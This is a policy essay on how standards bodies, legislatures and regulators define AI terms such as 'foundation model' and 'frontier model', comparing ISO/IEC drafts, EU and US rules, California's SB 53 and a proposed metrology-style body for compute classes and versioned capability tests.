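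ISO and the IEC published their standard on AI concepts and terminology on 19 July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it had no entries for "generative AI", "large language model" or "foundation model". ISO/IEC registered an amendment to add them on 27 October 2023, and the subcommittee began voting on a first draft a year later. National standards bodies voted on ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 1* (2025) between 25 August and 17 November 2025, and the close of that vote is the latest step on record. A Slovenian catalogue lists the amendment as unpublished and gives 17 March 2027 as the date for the European version. If that date holds, the amendment will have taken about 41 months from registration. The binary prefixes took about 31 months from formal proposal to publication, and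 the IEC considered them fairly urgent.

SC 42 does not seem to expect the first amendment to be enough. ISO/IEC started work on a second one on 26 October 2025, three weeks before the vote on the first closed.

### What the new entries cover

The draft adds 17 entries. It defines a foundation model as an AI model that people can use for, or readily adapt to, a wide range of tasks "in one or more domains". The definition in California's SB 53 is narrower because it also requires broad training data and a design for general output. A model that could do dozens of jobs in weather forecasting and nothing else could be a foundation model under the draft but not in California. If the draft passes unchanged, the term will have an international definition that covers some models excluded by California's legal definition.

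Neither the 2022 standard nor the new entries define "frontier model." SC 42 may have had good reason to leave it out. A definition that takes more than three years to publish has to stay useful for longer than that, and the models at the frontier change every few months.

The draft has two entries for "transformer", the type of neural network behind most language models. One covers any network that uses self-attention, a technique for working out how the parts of a sequence relate to one another. The other covers only networks with both an encoder and a decoder, as in the original 2017 design. The GPT models have no encoder, so they are transformers under the first entry but not the second. The subcommittee could have renamed one of the two, as the IEC did with the kilobyte, but it gave them separate numbers, which distinguish the two meanings only when writers cite them.

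The draft also covers safety, describing AI alignment as the effort to ensure that a system's use and outcomes "are aligned with the values and expectations of humans". This description uses "aligned" to explain "alignment" and doesn't specify whose values count.

### Lists by governments

European and American officials tried a quicker method. Through the Trade and Technology Council, which the EU and the United States set up in 2021, six experts, three of them from NIST, drew up a joint list of AI terms. The first edition appeared in May 2023 with 65 terms. The second, *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, followed in April 2024, adding 13 terms and changing 24 old ones.

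The experts worked quickly because they mostly reused existing definitions. They took "AI system" from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, and built "machine learning" partly from ISO/IEC 22989. They marked a term "pending" and left it out when the relevant laws and official documents had no fixed definition of it, and they set aside public comments about those terms. This method works well for collecting agreed definitions, but it excludes most disputed ones.

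Between the two editions, the officials asked for comments and received 34 contributions in four weeks. Nobody commented on 24 of the 65 terms, and the experts took this as evidence of an emerging consensus. That interpretation is generous, because people who write to a government usually do so about the few terms that bother them.

Official lists can define even simple words differently. The EU-US list defines a prompt as an input that describes either a task for a generative AI system or the information it should respond to. In the ISO/IEC draft, a prompt provides "overarching instructions" on how to process the input. An article pasted in without instructions is a prompt under the first definition but probably not under the second.

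No third edition of the EU-US list is known. The experts prepared the second edition for the council's sixth ministerial meeting, the last before the American administration changed in January 2025.

In 2023 NIST released its own glossary, *The Language of Trustworthy AI*, which often gives several definitions of a term with their sources and leaves the reader to choose. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that works on the most advanced models, tests models and writes guidance, but it cannot require a company to use "frontier model" or "High capability" in a particular sense.

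Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the US AI Safety Institute became CAISI that June. In December, the international network to which both belong also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its founding members in November 2024 were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The new name fits the network's work better, because governments with different politics can cooperate more easily on measurement than on other parts of AI safety.

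UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight areas of agreement that the network published in February 2026. The network agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before they design it, and report their methods in enough detail for others to repeat them. Evaluators should also try to estimate performance realistically, which may mean looking for a model's best result or its result in ordinary use, depending on the test's purpose. The other five areas are checking transcripts for problems, estimating uncertainty, reporting each evaluation separately, stating the main findings in plain language, and considering how a model performs in different languages and cultures.

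The eight principles for good measurement do not specify a test harness, a budget or a pass mark, so two laboratories could follow them all and still get different scores for the same model. The network's members had not agreed on how flexible report templates should be, how much to publish about dangerous abilities, or how to test a whole product rather than the model inside it. The UK, which coordinates the network in 2026, planned to expand the principles into more detailed guidance later in the year.

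### How a definition becomes law

A glossary has no legal force until a law adopts it. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference, and it is how NIST's definition of "giga" came to protect SanDisk in the *Dinan* case. On the cover of its draft, ISO/IEC asks reviewers to consider that national regulations may one day refer to the text.

*Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) explains that American law treats statutes and regulations differently when they adopt outside standards. A federal agency that adopts a standard in a regulation must specify the version. If the standards body later publishes a better one, the old version remains the law until the agency amends the regulation. Congress can write a statute that follows future versions. The federal definition of "drug" refers to the United States Pharmacopeia, a reference work published by a private non-profit, so a new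 edition can change what the law covers. For toys, Congress adopted the safety standards of ASTM International, a private standards organisation, and told the consumer safety regulator to bring later revisions into its rules. State rules can differ, and California's regulations on self-driving cars already allow for later revisions of SAE's levels.

If a statute defined "frontier model" by reference to the current version of a named standard, the legal meaning could change without a vote in Congress. Whoever controlled the standard would control who had legal duties, so AI companies would have a strong reason to send people to the meetings where it was written. This is hypothetical for now, because neither ISO nor the IEC has defined the term.

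### Rules written by agencies

Congress often puts a general definition in a statute and an agency fills in the details by regulation. To change a regulation, an agency normally publishes a proposal, waits for public comments, responds to them and publishes a final rule, which takes effect 30 to 60 days later. The White House also reviews the more important rules, which typically adds several months. Van Arsdale and Frazier cite estimates from several agencies that range from six months to more than four years. The average is 3.5 years at the Food and Drug Administration and 1.5 years at the Department of Transportation. Small changes to a definition might go faster.

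An agency can skip some or all of these steps if it has good cause, for example in an emergency. One agency used this exception for decades to issue weekly limits on sales of certain crops, because nobody could predict the weather and the market a month ahead. A federal appeals court accepted that reasoning in 1992. An AI regulator could make a similar case for a threshold that goes out of date quickly, but it would have to persuade a judge that the need was urgent, which would probably be hard if it had set the threshold too low three years earlier. Congress can also avoid this problem by writing a shorter procedure into the statute.

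In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by the number of theoretical operations they could perform per second. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, recounts how ordinary commercial machines soon passed the threshold. The Clinton administration raised it repeatedly to avoid hurting American manufacturers. Eventually the unit became obsolete, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best". Raising a compute threshold for AI on schedule may likewise not be enough, because the number of operations may stop being a useful guide to what a model can do.

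President Biden's executive order was the first American attempt to have an agency define advanced AI models. It required the Commerce Department to replace the order's temporary threshold of 10^26 operations with technical conditions and keep them up to date. The department proposed a reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

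#### What the courts will accept

Recent Supreme Court decisions have given agencies less room to interpret vague statutes. For forty years, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, a doctrine called Chevron deference. The Court ended that practice in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now decide for themselves what an ambiguous law means.

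Congress told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", but the definition in the statute left some sizes in doubt. In 2010 the department issued a rule covering motors from 0.25 to 3 horsepower, and manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor of more than 1 horsepower was not small. A court found the statute ambiguous, deferred to the department and upheld the rule. Today a court would choose the better reading itself instead of deferring, so the department might well lose. A regulator deciding whether a distilled model was a "frontier model" could face the same kind of challenge.

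Two other doctrines matter less for now. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political significance. Van Arsdale and Frazier think defining "frontier AI" could plausibly be such a matter. The nondelegation doctrine requires Congress to give an agency some guiding principle when it hands over rule-making power. Some lawyers expected the Supreme Court to make that test much stricter, but the Court kept the existing, lenient version in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* in June 2025.

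Congress can avoid most of these problems by explicitly authorising an agency to define a term and revise the definition. But if the statute lets the agency change only the number of operations, the agency can't switch to a different measure when compute stops being a good one, as supercomputer regulators eventually needed to do.

Congress has sometimes defined terms by list rather than by description. Under federal pesticide law, a "pest" includes any organism that the head of the Environmental Protection Agency declares to be one. Under toxic substances law, a chemical counts as new if it isn't on the agency's inventory. *Legal Considerations* suggests that "frontier model" could work similarly, with a model leaving the category once regulators understand its risks well enough. That would partly address coverage drift, because old models would drop out, but somebody would still have to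 decide when a model was well understood, and companies would lobby over each decision.

### Europe and California

The AI Act lets the European Commission change its threshold of 10^25 operations by delegated act, without a new law. The Commission adopts a delegated act itself, but the European Parliament or the member states can block it within a few months. The Commission can use the same power to add benchmarks and other indicators.

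The Commission seems not to have used its power to change the threshold. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (July 2025) reported that the Commission would brief member states on its plans that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) found that the Commission had still not committed to a revision, although tens of models were about to pass the threshold. The rules became enforceable on 2 August, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026), and there is no known change to the threshold.

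During the same period the EU amended the Act itself. Hogan Lovells' *EU legislators agree to delay for high-risk AI rules* reports that the Commission proposed in late 2025 to delay the rules on high-risk AI uses, such as hiring and credit decisions, and that the Parliament and member states reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026. According to the National Law Review, the main deadline moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, while the rules for general-purpose models kept their original timetable.

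Changing the Act required the agreement of both the Parliament and the member states and took about half a year. Changing the threshold requires much less, but it hasn't happened in more than two years. A deadline probably explains the difference. Companies faced new duties in August 2026, so legislators had to act before then. A threshold that covers too many models gets a little worse each month, but nothing forces a decision.

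Under California's SB 53, the California Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, but it can only recommend changes. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider how easy the definitions are to apply and check, and the thresholds in international standards and federal law. It must also consider the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government. Its recommendations must align with any federal definition as far as the purposes of the state law allow.

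The department can only recommend changes to the legislature, which would then have to pass a bill. Ordinary California bills take effect on 1 January of the following year, so a change recommended in the first report would probably not apply until January 2028. By then, some of the evidence would be at least 19 months old, because the department stopped accepting comments at the end of May 2026.

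The final version of California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, would have allowed faster changes to the compute threshold. A state agency could have set it by regulation from 1 January 2027, the date by which the first report under SB 53 is now due. But the bill also had a $100 million cost threshold, which only the legislature could have changed.

### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals from members of Congress for regulating advanced AI. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None has become law.

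| Proposal | What the regulator would decide | Who would test the models |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Rep. Lori Trahan | How the evaluation system works, but no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
| MONITOR Act, from Sen. Adam Schiff | Whether a company may release an advanced model | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Safety standards, limits on how fast capabilities grow, and required levels of human oversight | Government evaluators inside the companies |

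The original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But none of the current proposals would override stronger state laws, so a federal definition would not automatically replace the ones in California, New York and Illinois.

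The SAFE AI Act would give CAISI the most to define. CAISI could require companies to set and keep to limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to developing frontier models. A limit on inputs is fairly easy to write, since developers already count their operations. A limit on the growth of capabilities needs a unit, and equal increases in METR's time horizon, the best measure available, don't yet represent equal gains in capability. If CAISI allowed capabilities to double every six months, a company and its government evaluators could disagree about whether a new model had doubled them, even if both had credible measurements. CAISI would also have to define "meaningful human oversight", which depends as much on judgement as "safe" does.

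The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quotes Jacobs, a sponsor, as saying that the proposal is "built to adapt as the technology changes". That may prove true once it is running, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. The Commerce Secretary would have emergency powers to halt a model almost at once.

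### Which routes could keep up?

Time horizons have been doubling about every 3.6 months. The table shows how much they would grow at that pace while each body was changing a definition.

| Route | Time | Growth in time horizons over that time |
|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act, objection period alone | 3 months | 1.8 times |
| Federal rule, fastest estimate | 6 months | 3 times |
| California, from the first report to a new law | 12 months | 10 times |
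| Federal rule, Transportation average | 18 months | 32 times |
| SAFE AI Act, before most measures start | 18 months | 32 times |
| ISO/IEC amendment, from registration to the planned European version | About 41 months | About 2,500 times |
| Federal rule, Food and Drug Administration average | 42 months | About 3,300 times |

The last two rows are not forecasts, because nobody knows whether the pace will hold for three and a half years, and it was slower when SC 42 began its amendment. But even the 18-month rows are troubling, since growth of 32 times would take the longest time horizon of today's public models from 27 hours to 864, or more than five months of full-time work.

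On these figures, a delegated act in Europe or a rule under a shortened American procedure could keep a numerical threshold roughly current, if either were used. An executive order can be quicker. The White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. But a later president can cancel such measures as quickly as Trump cancelled Biden's order. Ordinary federal rulemaking and California's annual cycle are too slow for a number that needs to rise several times a year, though they might manage one that changes every two or three years.

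Speed matters less for some terms. "Foundation model" means much the same as it did in 2023, so SC 42's slowness has mostly been an inconvenience. A description of a dangerous ability can also stay the same for years, but the tests for it have to change, and three years of international balloting would be too slow for each new version.

Quick changes also burden the companies that must comply. A developer that began a six-month training run under one threshold could finish it under another, with duties it hadn't planned for. Regulators could reduce the problem by applying each new threshold only to runs that start after its publication, but models already in training would then stay under the old rules.

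## Could a body modelled on the SI process fix the AI terms?

An international body could fix the AI terms that describe a measurement, such as a class of training compute or a score on a particular test. It could also make "frontier model" less confusing, although the models the term covers would keep changing. Copying the CGPM alone would achieve little, because it meets only about every four years. If AI time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about 10,000-fold between meetings. Metrologists do most of their work between conferences, and an AI standards body could usefully copy that part of the process.

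### What copying the process would require

The SI Brochure defines each unit in a few lines. Separate instructions (*mises en pratique*) explain how a laboratory can produce the unit, and expert committees can update them without a vote of the conference. An AI body could split its work the same way. It would keep a stable definition, such as "can attack a defended company network without human help", and experts would choose the network, tools and token budget for the test.

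The SI side of this table follows Cai (2020), *The Case of the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM)*, a study for the OECD.

| Part of the SI process | What it does | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| General conference, about every four years | Member states vote on definitions | Governments vote on the wording of a few terms |
| International committee, once or twice a year, and ten consultative committees | Experts prepare changes and look after the methods | Experts revise test procedures several times a year |
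| National metrology institutes | Make measurements and compare results | National AI institutes test the same model and compare results |
| SI Brochure | Gives the current definitions in numbered editions | A free public text with version numbers and a list of changes |
| Partner bodies such as the IEC | Write detailed standards in their own fields | ISO/IEC and others write detailed standards |

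The comparisons between laboratories would probably help most with capability levels. In the 1990s, American companies operating abroad had to send their instruments back to the United States for calibration to satisfy regulators. Since 1999, national measurement institutes have had an arrangement to accept one another's calibration certificates. To support it, they measure the same thing, publish how far their results differ, and review one another's claims about what they can measure. By 2020, the public database covered more than 1,500 of these comparisons.

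Suppose British and Japanese testers ran the same procedure on the same model, and the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts in London and 3 of 10 in Tokyo. Chance alone could explain that gap, so the testers would know to run more attempts before a legislator made a legal duty depend on the score.

A member institute could start an update to a test by reporting that the 32-step network attack has become too easy. The expert committee would publish a harder draft and take comments for six weeks from anyone, including companies. Three institutes would then run both versions on the same models. The committee would issue version 2 but keep version 1 in use for a year, so that regulators could see how the scores relate. Metrologists took similar care when they redefined the kilogram, choosing a value for the Planck constant that left existing weights with the same mass.

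Membership would be harder to arrange. Any state may join the Metre Convention, and each member state has one vote. As of February 2025 it had 64 member states and 37 associates, which take part in the comparisons but cannot vote (BIPM, 2025). Governments accept an equal vote on the metre partly because little money depends on the result. The United States and China might not accept an equal vote on a definition that determines which of their companies have duties.

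The body could reduce that problem by defining the scale and leaving each government to choose its own threshold. Metrology already divides the work similarly, with a separate organisation, the International Organization of Legal Metrology, dealing with how laws apply to measurements and measuring instruments.

### Who could host it

ISO and the IEC have the most experience with definitions. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) describes their AI subcommittee, SC 42, as the most active and established international body in the field. SC 42's members include Brazil, Egypt, Germany and India. But it has no laboratories of its own, and its amendment on generative AI will have taken more than three years to complete.

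The international network of AI institutes has the testers such a body would need. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced in July that the network had completed its first guidance document on best practice, about five months after publishing its general principles, which is fast for an international committee. However, the network has no treaty, and its ten members do not include China or India. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* rated a group of much the same countries high in responsiveness and expertise but low in legitimacy.

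CAISI, the American centre, belongs to NIST, which already interprets the metric system for the United States. Other countries would have no vote in its decisions, though, and they couldn't adopt its definitions if those were unpublished. American policy on advanced AI has not always been public. In July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed the meaning of "frontier model" among the open questions about a voluntary testing scheme. According to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026), the White House finalised the scheme in August but had still not released it in September.

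The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, already writes definitions. Its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) separates thresholds based on capability, the likelihood or severity of harm, compute, and scenarios. These distinctions are useful, and the Forum's members know their models better than outsiders do. But the members also fund the Forum and would have to follow any rules based on its definitions.

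A United Nations body would have the widest membership. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts that France's national AI commission recommended a new World AI Organization to set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them. The Paris summit of February 2025 ended without one. The ITU is already a UN agency, but it has no laboratory for testing AI models, and its retreat over "4G" suggests that wide membership would not be enough to stop companies from using a word as they liked.

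The metrologists could also define the AI terms themselves. The United States and China both belong to the Metre Convention. AI was among the most popular subjects at the BIPM's October 2024 workshop for directors of national metrology institutes, according to BIPM's *NMI Directors' Workshop Highlights AI as a Key Topic for Metrology* (2024). Agnès Delaborde of France's metrology laboratory spoke there about using metrology to control generative AI. But the CIPM once doubted that it could influence what computer makers called 1,024 bytes, and it would have even less authority over the term "frontier model".

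A joint arrangement looks more promising than any single host. SC 42 could publish the vocabulary, and the institutes could maintain the tests. Eight organisations, including the BIPM, ISO and the IEC, already maintain a shared vocabulary for metrology through the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology.

### Renaming "frontier model"

*A Frugal AI Framework for India* (November 2026) finds that "frontier AI" still has no agreed definition and that some people dismiss the term as hype. The IEC gave one of the two meanings of "kilobyte" a new name, and the same approach could separate the relative sense of "frontier model" from the compute sense.

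The word "frontier" suits a relative definition, because people expect a frontier to move. Writers would always add a date, as in "a frontier model as of December 2026". The body would also have to choose one rule for comparing models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) offers a suitable one, which counts a model as frontier if it trails the best by no more than a year across a wide range of general benchmarks, though the body would need to name the benchmarks.

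The compute sense would get a name that includes its number. A "class 26 model" would be one whose training took at least 10^26 operations but fewer than 10^27. The EU's threshold would be class 25 and the American one class 26. If California raised its threshold tenfold, it would replace 26 with 27, and no word would change its meaning. (SI prefixes could do the same job, since 10^26 operations are 100 yottaFLOP, but few legislators know the prefix "yotta".) The definition would also have to specify what counts as training. The European rule, which includes operations used to generate training data, leaves fewer gaps.

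For dangerous capabilities, testers would report a result on a named procedure, with its version, rather than assign a class name. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as its trained parameters and architecture, and a system as the model plus other components. By that definition, a score that depends on a harness belongs to a system, so testers should name the harness too.

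The table applies the three terms to Oak, Hazel and Birch, the invented models used earlier to compare definitions. The test results are also invented. All are for version 2 of the 32-step attack, with the same harness and 100 million tokens per attempt.

| Model | Frontier model? | Compute class | Attacks completed, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak (large, overtaken) | Yes as of December 2025, no as of December 2026 | 26 | 2 of 10 |
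| Hazel (small, distilled) | Yes as of December 2026 | 24 | 7 of 10 |
| Birch (mid-sized, recent) | No as of December 2026 | 25 | 0 of 10 |

Under the existing definitions, Oak and Hazel each count as a frontier model in some places but not others. With the new terms, readers can see that Hazel is the most capable of the three and took the least compute. A legislature that wanted to cover both Oak and Hazel could write its law for models in class 26 and above, plus any model that completes the attack at least once.

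"Frontier model" would still have coverage drift, because different models would qualify each month. The date would make this visible, and "Oak was a frontier model as of December 2025" would remain true. The term could also have meaning drift. The body would have to replace benchmarks once every leading model had nearly perfect scores, and the new set might favour different abilities. In conversation people would probably leave out the date, as they say "gigs" for both kinds of gigabyte.

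Oak will stay in class 26 unless somebody trains it further, but the significance of the class will change as more models join it. A test result also stays fixed, but it can go out of date. If a better harness let Oak complete five attacks out of ten, the old result would still be correct, but it would no longer be a good guide to what an attacker could do.

The renaming would also share the weakness of the binary prefixes, since one side would have to do most of the work. California, New York and Illinois use "frontier model" for the compute sense and have only just agreed on the wording. Changing it would help them little in court, because judges apply a statute's definition whatever the label. The change would mainly help readers who compare laws, companies and countries. Like other optional additions, "class 26" would do no harm if few people used it.

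### What others have proposed

No published call for a "BIPM for AI" is known. The closest on the scientific side is Perrier, who wants a systematic method for creating new units and categories, so that nobody simply declares that a new capability or risk class exists. But this is a theory of measurement, and some institution would still have to apply it.

Most institutional proposals would give the job to existing bodies. Cihon (2019) argued for working through the established international standards organisations. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds* proposes that AI institutes and companies develop thresholds together, with the OECD contributing expertise or chairing the work.

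Two American think tanks prefer a national solution. Maldonado (2026), writing for the Center for Data Innovation in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, wants Congress to direct CAISI to develop a "dynamic definition" based on the abilities that make a model dangerous. CAISI would consult the private sector and update the definition regularly. Maldonado sees no strong technical basis for the compute thresholds, which miss distilled models and ignore the computation that reasoning models do to answer each question.

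That criticism is sound, but the proposed remedy combines two meanings of the word. Maldonado hopes to identify models that represent both "today's technological frontier and tomorrow's greatest risks". A definition based on risk would keep covering Oak, while one based on the frontier would drop it. CAISI would have to choose one meaning or define two terms.

In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) also wants a dynamic and ideally capability-based definition. Sexton would give the federal government authority to define capabilities, with guidance from CAISI and the international network of institutes, and argues that only the federal government can guarantee one up-to-date standard across state and national borders. Congress can set a standard for the states, but not for other countries such as France or Japan.

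The memo shows how much a rule for comparison is needed. It lists seven frontier models as of May 2026, one from each of seven companies, so the list reads more like a set of leading developers than the result of a ranking. It omits Anthropic's Mythos Preview, perhaps because few people had access to it, although that model did better on the 32-step attack than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which is on the list.

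Anterola and colleagues, of Brown University and the French AI safety centre CeSIA, propose a common minimum and a shared measurement procedure. Of the three proposals, theirs is the closest to the SI process because it starts with how to measure. They expect enforcement to need an oversight body that can audit companies and impose consequences, but no such body exists yet.

### Is it too early?

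In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write that policymakers who act too soon may entrench policies that don't work, while those who wait may expose society to serious risks. Some evidence supports waiting. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which draws on expert opinion, found it still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them.

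Governments made one attempt at the Seoul summit in May 2024, when they planned to identify thresholds for severe AI risk with companies and academics and to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (January 2026) reported that nobody had published a single authoritative set. The science may not have been ready, but a series of summits with changing hosts and no permanent staff is also poorly suited to finishing technical work. The CCU might not have made much progress on the kilobyte under those conditions either.

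One answer is that people can agree on a scale before it is perfect. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out that many scales and units rest on consensus rather than ground truth. Metrologists long defined the second by the Earth's rotation, and changed the definition when they found a better one.

But when others copy an early definition, they can also copy its mistakes. Sun and colleagues reviewed more than 80 official documents and 896 academic records and found that most official definitions of "AI system" and "AI model" descend from the OECD's. This made the definitions more alike, but it also spread the OECD's vagueness about where a model ends and a system begins. Sun and colleagues think later OECD revisions made the confusion worse.

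The boundary between an app and its underlying model can decide who is to blame. In a Chinese case about the app AlienChat, the court convicted the app's developers of producing obscene material and did not hold the underlying model responsible. A numbered, dated definition would at least be easier to correct, if laws and companies refer to the current version instead of copying the text.

Some terms are also readier for a shared definition than others. The body could define compute classes now, since developers already count operations. A shared cyber test could follow soon, because several models have already been tested on the 32-step attack. Biology terms would have to wait for better evidence about the later stages of an attack.

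### Would the companies take it over?

Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, argue that AI companies already benefit from the prestige of standards without doing the work of agreeing on them. In other technical fields, experts first agree on a standard and testers then check products against it. AI companies often write and publish evaluations first, then describe them in the language of standards. There is little agreement about which evaluations suit which purpose, so a company can pick the ones that make it look good.

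The same argument applies to calls for delay. Abdu and Jacobs quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, telling a Senate committee that AI testing was "in its infancy" compared with the testing of aeroplanes and cars. Amodei was right, and he wanted funding for better measurement. But Abdu and Jacobs think the comparison also served to postpone regulation and keep industry experts at the centre of it.

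Abdu and Jacobs don't think making evaluations more like standards would solve the problem. It could give the evaluations more authority while hiding political choices, such as whose safety counts. They still want proper standards, as long as the standards come before the evaluations and somebody represents the public interest when experts write them.

The SI process offers some protection against company influence. Member governments provide most of the BIPM's budget of about €13 million a year, in shares based on the United Nations scale, and companies have no vote. National institutes fill the expert committees. An AI body could copy all of this and publish every comment it received from a company.

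It would still depend on the companies more than the BIPM does. A national laboratory can measure a kilogram without anybody's permission, but AI testers need companies to give them access to models. Singer and colleagues acknowledge that much of the expertise is also in the companies. People move between the companies and outside groups, and the report by Singer and colleagues lists one contributor who has since joined Anthropic and one adviser who has since joined OpenAI.

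People who oppose a definition may also object to the power to update it. A California State Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 lists changes that the bill's supporters made "to address opposition concerns". An earlier version let the Attorney General adjust the bill's definition of a covered developer by regulation. The later version replaced this power with an annual report limited to recommendations, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. A treaty body would be harder to weaken this way than a clause in an unfinished bill, but governments would have to agree to the treaty first.

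### Would rival governments agree?

Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the two countries moving further apart on AI. Governments also compete over standards. America's AI Action Plan, which Abdu and Jacobs quote, calls for using standards bodies to "counter authoritarian influence". In July 2025 China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation of its own. The EU already uses a different threshold from the American states and a different name for the models above it.

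Western governments agree more than these differences suggest. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American state bills, including ones in Michigan and Massachusetts, share their core priorities with international approaches, although it calls the consensus imperfect. This agreement would help a body made up of allies, but it would not bring in China, whose companies make the strongest open-weight models.

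Countries have cooperated on measurement despite worse political conflicts than those over AI. France and Germany both signed the Metre Convention in 1875, four years after they had fought a war. Juan (Ada) Cai, an engineer on loan from China's national metrology institute, wrote the OECD's study of the BIPM. Countries that disagree about speed limits can still agree on the length of a kilometre, and a body that defined only compute classes and test procedures would need the same limited kind of agreement.

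The comparison with the SI is limited because some AI tests are sensitive. A realistic test of cyber attacks would reveal something about the attacks its developers know, whereas nobody gains a military advantage by keeping the length of the metre secret. Rival governments could probably agree on how to count training compute, and they might share a reporting format for tests, but they are unlikely to share the most sensitive tests.

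### Would a translation table do as well?

An easier alternative is to let everyone keep their own definitions and publish a table that converts between them. This works well for some units. The United States still posts speed limits in miles per hour, but since 1959 the mile has been exactly 1,609.344 metres, so there is no need to settle which unit is better. Multiplying a disk's capacity in gigabytes by 0.9313 gives its capacity in gibibytes.

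Several partial tables for AI already exist. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares companies' safety frameworks with international standards for risk management. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* sets out the main types of threshold, but warns that these terms have no universally accepted definitions. Researchers can publish such tables without agreement from governments or companies, and can correct them within days.

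For compute thresholds, a table would do nearly everything a new body could. The EU's 10^25 and California's 10^26 differ by a factor of ten and in a few rules about what to count, which a page of notes could explain. Relative definitions of "frontier model" are also easy to compare if each states its rule and date.

Unlike units of measurement, capability levels have no conversion factor. A table can put OpenAI's High level in biology beside Anthropic's CB-1, but a reader still can't work out from one company's verdict what the other would have decided. To learn that, somebody has to test the same model under both definitions, using a common procedure.

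A table for many companies also tends to produce a shared vocabulary. Nine of the twelve company policies that METR compared had capability thresholds. Translating directly between every pair of these nine would take 36 comparisons for each type of risk, and a company that rewrote its policy would put eight of them out of date. Translating each policy's thresholds into one common scale takes nine, and a rewrite affects only one. Anterola and colleagues use such a scale when they convert cyber thresholds into expected harm per year. Once everyone uses a common scale, somebody has to maintain it, number its versions and decide when to change it.

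A table alone also leaves companies without legal certainty. *Legal Considerations* warns that an uncertain definition can lead some companies to do more than the law requires and others to do too little and face penalties. SanDisk won its case because a statute had adopted NIST's definition of "giga". An AI developer that relied on a researcher's conversion table would not have that protection unless a legislature or regulator adopted the table.
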